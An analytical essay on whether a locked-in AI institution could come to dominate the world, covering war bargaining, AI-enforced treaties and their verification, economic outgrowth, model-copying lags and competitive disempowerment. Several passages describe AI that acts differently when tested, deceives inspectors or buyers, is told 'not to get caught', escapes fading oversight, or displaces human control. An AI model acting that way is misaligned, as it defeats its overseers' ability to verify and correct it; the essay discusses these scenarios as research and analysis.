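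Analysts disagree about whether attackers have the advantage even in Earth's orbit, where militaries already operate. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in military technology, mobility and surveillance favour attackers there. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the common belief in an offensive advantage a misperception that encourages arms races. Nobody can therefore be confident about whether the weapons of a mature civilization would favour attack or defence.

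Defence dominance among the stars would come too late to reverse the charter state's decline. The state might keep a share of what people settled roughly equal to its share of the world's resources when settlement began, whether that was a quarter or 1%. Assadi points out in his Hear This Idea interview that even a rule against violence would not stop competition before then, because the groups most determined to grab stars might still end up with most of them.

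### Why rivals fail to agree

If war is costly, both sides could do better by agreeing in advance to the result they expect from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they often fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. War is worth 50 to the first state (60 − 10) and 30 to the second (40 − 10). Any division that gave the first state between 50 and 70 would leave both better off than they would be by fighting.

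Fearon's first explanation for the failure is private information. If the first state thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and the second thinks the first has only 50%, the first will not accept less than 65 and the second will not give up more than 60. They could settle the disagreement by comparing their military secrets, but revealing a secret can destroy its value. For example, the United States might want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, but not by revealing their locations.

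Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might one day use something similar to prove that it had at least a certain number of working missiles while keeping their locations secret. But the same technologies may also help states deceive each other, and Assadi thinks it is too early to say which effect will be stronger.

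Fearon's other main explanation is that states cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement. In the example, the first state might accept 60 and then use its new strength to demand more. The problem is worse if one side is in decline. Suppose the charter state has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance in fifty years. Its rival can offer it half the territory now, but nobody can make the rival honour that division later. The charter state might prefer to fight while it still has an even chance. A growth gap could therefore cause a war long before the rival was strong enough to be sure of winning.

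One remedy is to require a deposit that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed large deposits of this kind for countries joining an environmental treaty. A deposit can work when it is larger than the gain from cheating, but conquering a state with a quarter of the world's output would be worth more than almost any deposit. Both sides would also have to trust whoever held the money.

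Fixed goals would help the charter state make commitments only if its charter gave it lasting reasons to keep them. An AI that treated promises only as a means to its ends would break them as soon as doing so served its charter. Even a perfectly reliable charter state would have trouble making lasting agreements with human rivals, since no government can guarantee what its successors will do. Agreements might therefore last longest between two locked-in AI institutions.

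### Treaties that AI systems enforce

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how an agreement between rivals might work. Two countries would write a treaty and make sure all their military and law-enforcement AI systems had the goal of upholding it. If either government later ordered an attack, its own forces would refuse. The treaty could last indefinitely, and both countries would save the cost of preparing for war.

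Each country would have to verify that the other's AI systems had this goal. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Assadi discusses a similar idea of Bostrom and Shulman's, in which rivals jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce a deal between them, so that neither has to trust a machine the other built alone.

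But working together on software does not guarantee that it does only what it appears to do. The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write C code that looked innocent to expert readers but secretly did something else. In 2015, the organizers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, on a scenario in which two countries had agreed to disarmament inspections. A program would compare measurements of an object with those of a real warhead and output only "yes" or "no", so that the inspectors learned no secrets. The winning entry secretly changed how much of the data the program analysed. An object with very little nuclear material could then pass as a warhead, so a country could pretend to dismantle weapons that it was keeping.

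Better programming methods would prevent some of these tricks. With formal verification, programmers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. But the two sides could still misunderstand the specification, or one of them could write it deceptively.

A large AI model is also much harder to inspect than a short program in C. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Assadi therefore doubts the common view that advanced AI systems will easily prove their intentions to each other. If they resemble today's systems, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains. In the Hear This Idea interview, he argues more hopefully that because believable promises are useful, people may design AI systems that can make them, if this doesn't require giving up much else.

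### Checking what a rival's AI is doing

Most recent proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips, because it is easier to count chips than to identify goals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules for AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips and identify six largely independent ways to check whether a state is following them. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

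Having several detection methods helps because a cheater has to evade them all. If each of six independent methods had a 50% chance of detecting a secret project, the project would have less than a 2% chance of going undetected.

But a locked-in AI institution has no human staff to blow the whistle, and a loyal AI would not report its own state. With only the three technical methods, the same project would have a 12.5% chance of escaping detection. The charter state could compensate by letting inspectors question copies of its AI in a secure building, which no human government could do with its leaders. The inspectors could put the same copy through thousands of simulated crises, but they might also find ways to manipulate or defeat the state.

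An agreement without effective checks may be worse than no agreement for a state that keeps its word. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. Rivals would also have to build a verification system while competing with each other. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between leading powers, particularly the United States and China, will intensify as AGI gets closer.

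### Lock-in shared among several powers

If defence or agreements held, several locked-in institutions could divide the world between them. Orwell's *1984* depicts such a world. Its three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, are so evenly matched and well protected by geography that no two of them together can conquer the third. All three have atomic bombs but have stopped using them. They fight constantly over the territory between them, and the war uses up goods that might otherwise make their people comfortable and educated enough to question their rulers.

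A forbidden book within the novel explains that governments once had to remain fairly realistic, because those that deceived themselves about the facts lost wars. Once conquest is impossible, a government can be inefficient and believe almost anything, so rivalry no longer forces the superstates' ruling parties to change.

The world's values would then be locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, even if the powers had different values and none of them dominated. Three charter states with three different religions, for example, would qualify.

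The arrangement depends on how many powers there are and how evenly they are matched. With three equal powers, each is safe from the other two combined if an attacker needs more than twice the defender's forces to win. With ten, each is safe from all the others combined only if an attacker needs more than nine times the defender's forces.

Survival among rivals also depends on growth. If one of three equal superstates grew one percentage point faster than the others, it would be as strong as both combined after about 70 years. After 350 years it would have about 94% of the three states' total output. Orwell's superstates avoid this problem because science in them has almost ceased. Charter states might be glad to agree to a similar halt, which would spare them the risk of replacing their AI systems. But each would need to be sure that the others had stopped too, because a state that secretly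 continued its research could overtake the rest.

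## Whether one institution could come to dominate without superintelligence

If a locked-in AI institution were dominant enough to forbid its rivals' research, it would not have to trust them to stop. Hanson doubted that anything short of "foom", in which one AI rapidly outstrips everyone else, could produce such dominance. But AI of roughly human level might produce it more slowly, by letting one organization grow far larger than any that people can manage, or one country outgrow the rest.

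### Why firms stop growing

Large firms already have advantages, such as being able to spread a fixed cost, like that of designing an engine, over more sales. Merging two monopolies can also raise output. Suppose one firm is the only maker of a component and another is the only maker of the machine that uses it. Production costs nothing, and at a price of p customers buy 100 − p machines. The component maker does best by charging 50, and the machine maker then does best by charging 75. They sell 25 machines and earn 1,875 between them. A merged firm would charge 50, sell 50 machines and earn 2,500.

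According to Dai, a company grows until the costs of coordinating its people cancel the gains from size. These costs rise faster than the number of people because people have different interests. Staff hide bad news and protect their careers, and managers spend time checking on them. If all the workers were AGIs loyal to the chief executive, almost all of these costs would disappear. Dai sees no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything.

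Even if copying removed almost all coordination losses, the remainder could still limit a firm's size, because copies with the same goal can misunderstand each other or do the same job twice. Suppose output per worker rises by about 7% whenever a firm doubles in size, but each worker loses 1% of the working day to coordination for every thousand colleagues. Output per worker is then highest at about 9,000 workers. If copying removed 99% of the coordination losses, the best size would be a hundred times larger, at about 900,000 workers, but still far smaller than a whole economy.

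### Groups of loyal copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes a related argument about emulations, programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do its work. It calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman applied the idea to intelligent software in general in a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

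Such a group could save a worker's state at peak concentration, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold. The group could also teach a skill to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Workers who cared about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted.

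In a competitive market, the wages of emulations would fall until they barely covered the cost of running the hardware. Even a modest advantage in productivity would then let one group outbid the others for computers. A country that banned such groups would be at a similar disadvantage against countries that allowed them. Shulman thought that if economies doubled every few weeks, one nation might gain most of the world's economic and military power this way.

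He added that such a nation might be harder to deter. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of its inhabitants. No ordinary population would accept that loss, but a group of copies that could double its hardware every month would be back to its old size in a little over three months. This argument would not apply to a charter state that had to protect human residents.

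Loyal copies would give the charter state a lead only if its rivals lacked them. Companies already start and delete copies of AI systems all the time, and the systems do not try to organize their work around surviving. If every country can use AI this way, productivity rises equally for all of them.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson rejects Shulman's larger conclusion. Evolution and human organizations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups such as teams, but much less in nations. He takes this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

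Hanson's other objection is that a group that keeps restarting one central mind loses what its copies learn in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge a diplomat's experience with an engineer's. The mind that is best on average may be worse at every job than the specialist in that job. The charter state could keep its specialists, but it would then have to check thousands of increasingly different minds for drift. Hanson concludes that copying might make organizations somewhat larger, but gives no reason to expect one that covers the world.

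His examples of large groups losing loyalty all involve members that nobody could copy or reset, so they may exaggerate the problem for AI. The objection about learning does not depend on those examples, and it is harder to answer.

### Local knowledge and central control

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could collect the knowledge it would need. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will wait for a delivery and which lorry is leaving half empty. Much of this knowledge goes out of date within hours, and some of it is hard to put into words.

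Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns more local knowledge into data that a firm can send to headquarters, and it lets headquarters process far more of that data. They illustrate this with a model that could describe a chain of cafés. A manager who owns the ovens works harder at learning local tastes, because the benefit remains if the manager leaves the chain. But headquarters can make the same effort more valuable by coordinating the cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more whenever:

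λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. α is the value that effort would have without headquarters, as a fraction of its value with headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of 50 cafés, central ownership is sure to win only if λ is more than 2.4. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, λ only has to be more than 1.2.

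The managers in this model need a personal stake to work hard. The charter state's copies would not, so the state could let a copy in every shop make its own decisions without losing control of any of them. Those with local knowledge would then make the decisions, as Hayek wanted. But each copy would still need to know how its choices affected everyone else. In a market, a rise in the price of tin gives all users a reason to economize, even if they don't know what caused the shortage. The state could run an internal market to generate such prices and compare them with those abroad. If it took over the whole world, it would lose both the foreign prices and the rivals that might reveal its mistakes.

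Some businesses have already moved decisions to the centre. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to its head office by satellite, and central managers decided what each one would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. They cite research linking concentration to spending on information technology. However, a market with four large firms competing with each other is still far from a market with one.

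They also list forces that work against dominance by one institution. AI systems may handle common situations well but rare ones badly, for lack of data. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, and a signal takes minutes to reach Mars. Local decisions may also be better in turbulent times, which could matter greatly to a state at war.

The law is another obstacle. Competition authorities can block mergers or break up companies, and privacy rules can stop a firm from pooling its data. These laws could prevent a company from absorbing a national economy, but they would not bind a government that chose to put its whole economy under one AI, as Dai expects some countries to do.

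Governments may also relax the rules for their own companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation. The companies then absorb industries such as energy and logistics, in what he calls an "AI black hole", and become partners of the security services. He regards competition policy as a critical defence. How far this concentration could go depends partly on how cheaply other companies could catch up with the best models.

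### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant through economic growth, without taking over any foreign firm or territory. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economic growth breaks no international norm, so rivals might have no clear moment to object.

If the charter state grew faster than its rivals, its share of world output would rise, just as it would fall if the state grew more slowly. The table shows how long the state would need to become dominant, starting from 25% of world output.

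| Growth lead over rivals | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 75% | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 110 years | 220 years | 400 years |
| 3 points | 37 years | 73 years | 135 years |
| 10 points | 11 years | 22 years | 40 years |
| 30 points | 4 years | 7 years | 13 years |

Davidson's historical precedent is Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison only makes sense for the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's, because eight times the US share of 25% would be 200%. An eightfold rise in that ratio, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the US share to 73%.

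But Britain started from a very small share of world output, and by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, it still produced only about 9% in 1870. It also lost its lead because other countries adopted its machines and methods. By 1913 the United States and Germany both had larger economies. The British example shows that a new technology can greatly enlarge one country's share, but not that the country can go on to dominate.

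### When larger economies grow faster

Today a large economy has no general tendency to grow faster than a small one. Davidson thinks AGI could change this. An economy could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more AI and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. His illustration uses this equation for output after t years:

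Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the charter state already produces 60% of world output, does not trade with anyone, and grows at 3% in the first year. A rival bloc produces the other 40% and therefore grows at 2% that year. The state's share of world output rises to about 86% after 30 years and about 98% after 33. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe growth only until land, energy or something else runs short.

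The same process would work against a charter state with 25% of output if the other 75% traded freely among themselves. If the bloc started at 3% growth and the state at 1%, the state's share would fall to about 4.5% after 30 years, compared with about 15% if the two-point gap stayed constant. Growth of this kind therefore favours whichever trading bloc has more than half the world's output. To benefit, the charter state would have to pass that mark by other means first, or join a larger bloc.

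The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson considers whether such a bloc would hold together. If 51 of 100 equal powers outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the other 25. Powers that foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51. A single country avoids the problem because its government can stop any region from breaking away, and a government of identical copies would find this especially easy.

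No country makes everything it needs. If the leader suddenly stopped trading, it might have to rediscover how to build the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that produced over half of world output before the break would still do so afterwards. It could also use the threat of a break to demand better terms of trade. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

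### Keeping the lead from being copied

Davidson considers copying the most convincing objection to his argument. Rivals can imitate technologies that the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for part of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technology. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing, and even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a model they rent, or take a robot apart to learn how it works.

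If rivals copied everything after a fixed delay, the leader's advantage would depend on how much the economy grew during that delay. Suppose the charter state would otherwise have 25% of world output, but reaches every stage of growth slightly earlier than its rivals.

| Time for output to double | Share with a three-month lead | Share with a six-month lead | Share with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
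| 24 years | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| 1 year | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| 3 months | 40% | 57% | 84% |
| 1 month | 73% | 96% | over 99% |

At growth rates close to today's, a lead of a few months gives almost no advantage. If output doubled every month, a six-month lead would be enough for temporary economic dominance. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology might allow doubling times of weeks, but he estimates that soon after AGI, machines and factories would take about a year to double. At that speed, the charter state would need a lead of more than a year and a half to reach 50%, and nearly six years to reach 95%.

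The state might try to lengthen its lead by refusing to export its best technology. This would be difficult for the United States because its AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. German workers might use American AI to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales, even to democratic allies, which would make Americans poorer in the short term.

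A charter state could make this sacrifice more easily, because no private company or disappointed voter could overrule its AI. Davidson thinks a group that had seized power in a coup might make a similar effort. But even a perfectly disciplined state would lose sales through secrecy. If those losses cut its growth lead from five percentage points to three, it would take 37 years to reach half of world output instead of 22. The restriction would be worthwhile only if open trade would have let its rivals close the gap.

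Secrets might also become easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, since nobody could place a human spy among them. The commenter thought that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The claim about secrecy is plausible for research done entirely by AI. But replacing human researchers would do less to protect products that customers could examine, or discoveries that a rival's AI could make for itself.

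### Whether a company could do it

A company would face the same difficulties and have much less time to overcome them. Davidson describes a company that first gains a monopoly on the best AI, which gives it nearly all of the world's useful cognitive labour. It would still need factories and robots, but the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other productive capital, far too much for any company to buy.

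Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its machines could copy themselves once a month, it would finish with $512 trillion. If they took a year to double, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. At that rate, it would take more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

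He considers success unlikely but surprisingly plausible. He later wrote that the calculation should start after AI has rapidly improved its own software, which would make such fast doubling easier. This change makes a takeover by a company look more likely, but it moves the scenario further from human-level AI. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene at any stage, since a company with that much industry could build an army.

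### From a short hold on power to a long one

An institution may be able to secure the distant future in stages, using each term in power to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that the hold on power can also deepen. A group might at first ensure only that it stays in office, and fix particular laws or values later. Society could therefore pass a point of no return well before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

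How far this can continue depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 1% chance of losing power in each year of a ten-year first term, and every term is twice as long as the one before. If the yearly risk only halves with each new term, the risk per term stays at about 10%, and they will eventually lose power. If the yearly risk drops by two thirds with each new term, they have about a 74% chance of never losing power. But if the charter state's rivals improved their weapons and AI quickly enough to keep the yearly risk at 1%, the state would have only about a 4% chance of completing its first five terms, which total 310 years.

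A growth lead would change this. With a lead of three percentage points, the charter state would have about 31% of world output after its first term, 45% after its second and 73% after its third. With a lead of 30 points, it would have about 87% after the first ten years. Rivals would probably become less dangerous to the state as it grew, so they would have to interrupt its growth early. They would have more than half of world output between them for 37 years with the smaller lead, but for less than four with the larger one.

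Rivals might use that time to impose an embargo, pool their research or attack. Davidson deliberately excludes military intervention from his analysis, although rivals would have a strong reason to intervene if they could see a state approaching dominance. But each rival might prefer to keep trading profitably and let another take the risk of acting. A state that hid its intentions, or adopted its charter only after it had become powerful, would give rivals less warning.

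In reply to MacAskill, one commenter pointed out that the argument assumes the leaders' motives stay constant as their power accumulates. Human leaders might use a secure decade to retire or introduce elections. A value-stable AI would keep the same motives from one term to the next. The escape velocity argument therefore applies better to a locked-in AI institution than to a human dictatorship, although stable motives would not slow the institution's rivals.

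Even an institution that dominated the world economy might not be able to control its rivals. A country with a few percent of world output could still have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. It might also catch up later by imitating the leader, whose growth would slow as it approached the limits of technology.

One way to make a temporary lead permanent is to seize resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and Forethought's essay considers a country that uses its lead to seize most of the rest. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's resources, and others could not undo this by copying its technology. It is less clear that a country with 60% could take 90%. Its rivals would know what was at stake and would presumably try to claim their share, unless the first to arrive had a decisive advantage.

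### How close anyone is now

One measure of how quickly a lead disappears is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

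The lag has varied without clearly growing. At release, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The same lag in days also gives the leader a larger advantage if progress speeds up.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months on a general index and 4.4 months on the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up on this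 measure in about eleven months, though such trends rarely hold exactly.

Models that are months behind can still be dangerous. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

The gap in computing capacity is much wider than the gap between models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

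Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. American export controls explain part of this gap.

China's models have stayed close despite this disadvantage, which suggests that copying still works. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes three ways Chinese companies kept up: they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in nearby countries, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. The next year or two should therefore test whether a leader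 can prevent copying.

A lead might also grow if AI sped up one developer's research more than its rivals'. The clearest sign of such an effect so far is METR's estimate that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster. If only Anthropic had this speedup, and it carried over fully into better models, a three-month lead would grow to about 14 months within a year. But the estimate compares Anthropic's research speed with and without AI, and its rivals use AI too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then took the lead in November.

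Among countries, the United States comes closest to the charter state's starting position. It produces about a quarter of world output and has most of the world's computing capacity. But several competing companies control its best AI, and they sell access to customers around the world.

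## What competition leaves standing when no one dominates

If no institution comes to dominate the world, one of the charter state's rivals may eventually defeat it. That would not necessarily return power to people, because the winner might be another AI institution. Such institutions could keep replacing each other for thousands of years without people regaining any influence over how they live.

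### When one AI institution replaces another

After the defeat of Nazi Germany, the kind of government each part of the country got depended heavily on which victors occupied it. By 1949 West Germans were electing their own parliament again, partly because the western occupiers answered to voters at home. In the east, the Soviet Union set up a new dictatorship that lasted four decades.

Even that dictatorship needed its people to work. When workers in East Berlin went on strike in 1953, the government withdrew the higher work quotas that had provoked them, although Soviet tanks then crushed the protests. An AI institution that conquered the charter state would take over factories that machines already ran, so a strike by the residents would do it almost no harm.

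A simple model shows why the number of remaining people-governed rivals matters. Suppose the world has ten equal territories, some governed by people and the rest by AI institutions. Each war between a people-governed territory and an AI-governed one moves one territory from the loser's side to the winner's, and the wars continue until one side governs all ten. The table gives the chance that people end up governing all ten.

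| People's chance of winning each war | Starting with 5 territories | Starting with 3 | Starting with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 45% | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| 40% | 12% | 4% | 1% |

If people start with no territory, their chance is zero. Wars among the AI institutions don't change these figures, no matter how many institutions they destroy. The model leaves out revolts, but a revolt would have to defeat an army that never refuses orders.

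People would be most likely to regain power if the victor were a state that they still governed. Such a state would probably use AI for most of its work too, so its voters would have to keep control of that AI. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that giving every AI system a vote would let whoever could afford the most computing buy elections. They suggest denying the vote to systems that merely follow a particular person's orders, or capping AI systems' total share of the vote.

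An unelected victor might still depend on people as soldiers, engineers or taxpayers. These people could then bargain with it, as the East Berlin workers did, but only until AI could replace them.

People might also make a deal before the war. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers a struggle in which advanced minds can commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Rival coalitions would then compete for allies, and some weaker parties could get a lasting guarantee of safety from the side that later wins. To get one, people would need something to offer while the outcome was still in doubt.

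The charter state's defeat could make people worse off. If its charter protected human residents and the victor's did not, those residents would lose that protection without gaining any power. How much people should hope for such a defeat therefore depends on whether competition leaves any rivals that people govern or that need people. Several writers argue that competition would remove both kinds of rival.

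### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour. He gives the example of companies that set goals and limits for their AI agents. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and occasionally more, so it will tend to perform better, and other companies will copy it.

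Oversight also disappears gradually in this story. When an agent has worked for months without needing correction, a company saves money by no longer checking it. Later, the AI systems design their own successors. A human lifetime might then include millions or billions of AI generations, which would give selection plenty of time. On this account, one developer building a well-meaning AI does not solve the problem, because somebody else's less scrupulous AI can outcompete it.

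Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusually broad sense. A later restatement of the argument, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), applies the word to anything that expands AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the motive. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers counts as selfish even if it sees nothing wrong with the layoffs. Competition could easily favour this kind of selfishness, since it already favours labour-saving machines. But Hendrycks concludes that the AI systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people, and that does not follow.

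Much also depends on who does the selecting. Farmers made sheep more docile than their wild ancestors by keeping the docile ones. If customers and courts punish dishonest AI, developers will make more copies of honest AI. Honest AI can also be profitable, as GPT-6 Astra was in the vending-machine tests. However, buyers can reward only the honesty they can observe, so they may select AI systems that deceive them well.

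Another objection is that AI developers could prevent the variation that selection needs. Bostrom thought they could nearly eliminate random copying errors, but he was less confident that they could prevent changes from learning, upgrades, or combining parts of different minds. Ruling those out might require a completely static society.

Even if every institution copied its goals perfectly, competition could still change which goals dominate the world. Bostrom notes that if some members of the original population already want to multiply as fast as possible, they will come to dominate without any mutation. The same is true of institutions that have each locked in different goals. Hendrycks's argument can therefore apply even if AI systems' values never drift, as long as institutions have different goals and those goals affect their growth.

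### A web of firms that nobody runs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story in 2021 about how people could lose control without any single AI trying to take it. In the story, companies automate their management, and investors favour those closest to full automation because they negotiate faster and handle more deals. Automated companies that produce materials, energy and machines soon trade mostly with one another. Their boards can no longer follow what they do, and regulators fall behind. Each company looks successful by the usual measures, but together they use up or pollute things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and oxygen.

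Critch called this network a production web. It sustains itself because the companies supply each other with everything they need. If any of them went bankrupt, a competitor would take its place, so turnover among the companies would not restore human control.

Christiano questioned why such companies would win. People who cared about human welfare could also invest in automated firms and spend the profits later, as his strategy-stealing argument suggests. Critch replied that these people could often gain influence most easily by buying or copying the processes that aim only at production. Those processes would have similar aims in every company and country, which would help them cooperate against their owners' interests.

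Christiano asked for an example of this cooperation. Suppose America and China both make widgets. An American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese firms for free would earn less than one that sold it, so competition would favour the seller. American owners would also want to sell it at a good price. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, as the makers of the component and the machine would in the earlier example. But ordinary profit-seeking firms would make the same agreement.

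Christiano seems right that nothing in the story makes firms pursue production for its own sake. But the story can work without that motive if owners cannot tell whether their companies still serve them. Critch's web lasts only while each company seems good enough for its owners to let it continue. If truthful AI advisers could explain what a company was doing, its owners could demand more of it.

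### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this kind of argument from firms to whole societies, describing a process they call gradual disempowerment. *Position*, a conference version of their paper, argues that AI could cause people to lose their influence in small steps, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. AI would become a competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

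Today governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. These needs give institutions a reason to serve people even when their leaders aren't especially kind. If AI removed these needs, losing one could lead to losing others. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might listen less to its citizens, and films and news made by AI might persuade those citizens that it was sensible to hand over more decisions.

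Davidson's main objection, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that this describes most people losing power, not everyone. If AI systems follow their owners' instructions and earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own them. AI advisers could invest for these owners, and governments could tax any AI systems that did earn money.

Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality. He sees no reason why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let competition ruin them too. Truthful advisers could warn them, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that an outcome in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but all humans are disempowered is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

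One reply is that leaders can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends it. A president or chief executive might likewise sign decisions that AI systems had made for the institution. But British kings knew they were losing power, and some resisted. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This history suggests that leaders would resist losing control to AI systems, though it doesn't show that they would win.

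Rulers might also give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and security in return for letting an AI do as it liked afterwards. Rulers who refused might then find it harder to compete with those who had accepted. Even if they would all gain from refusing together, they might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

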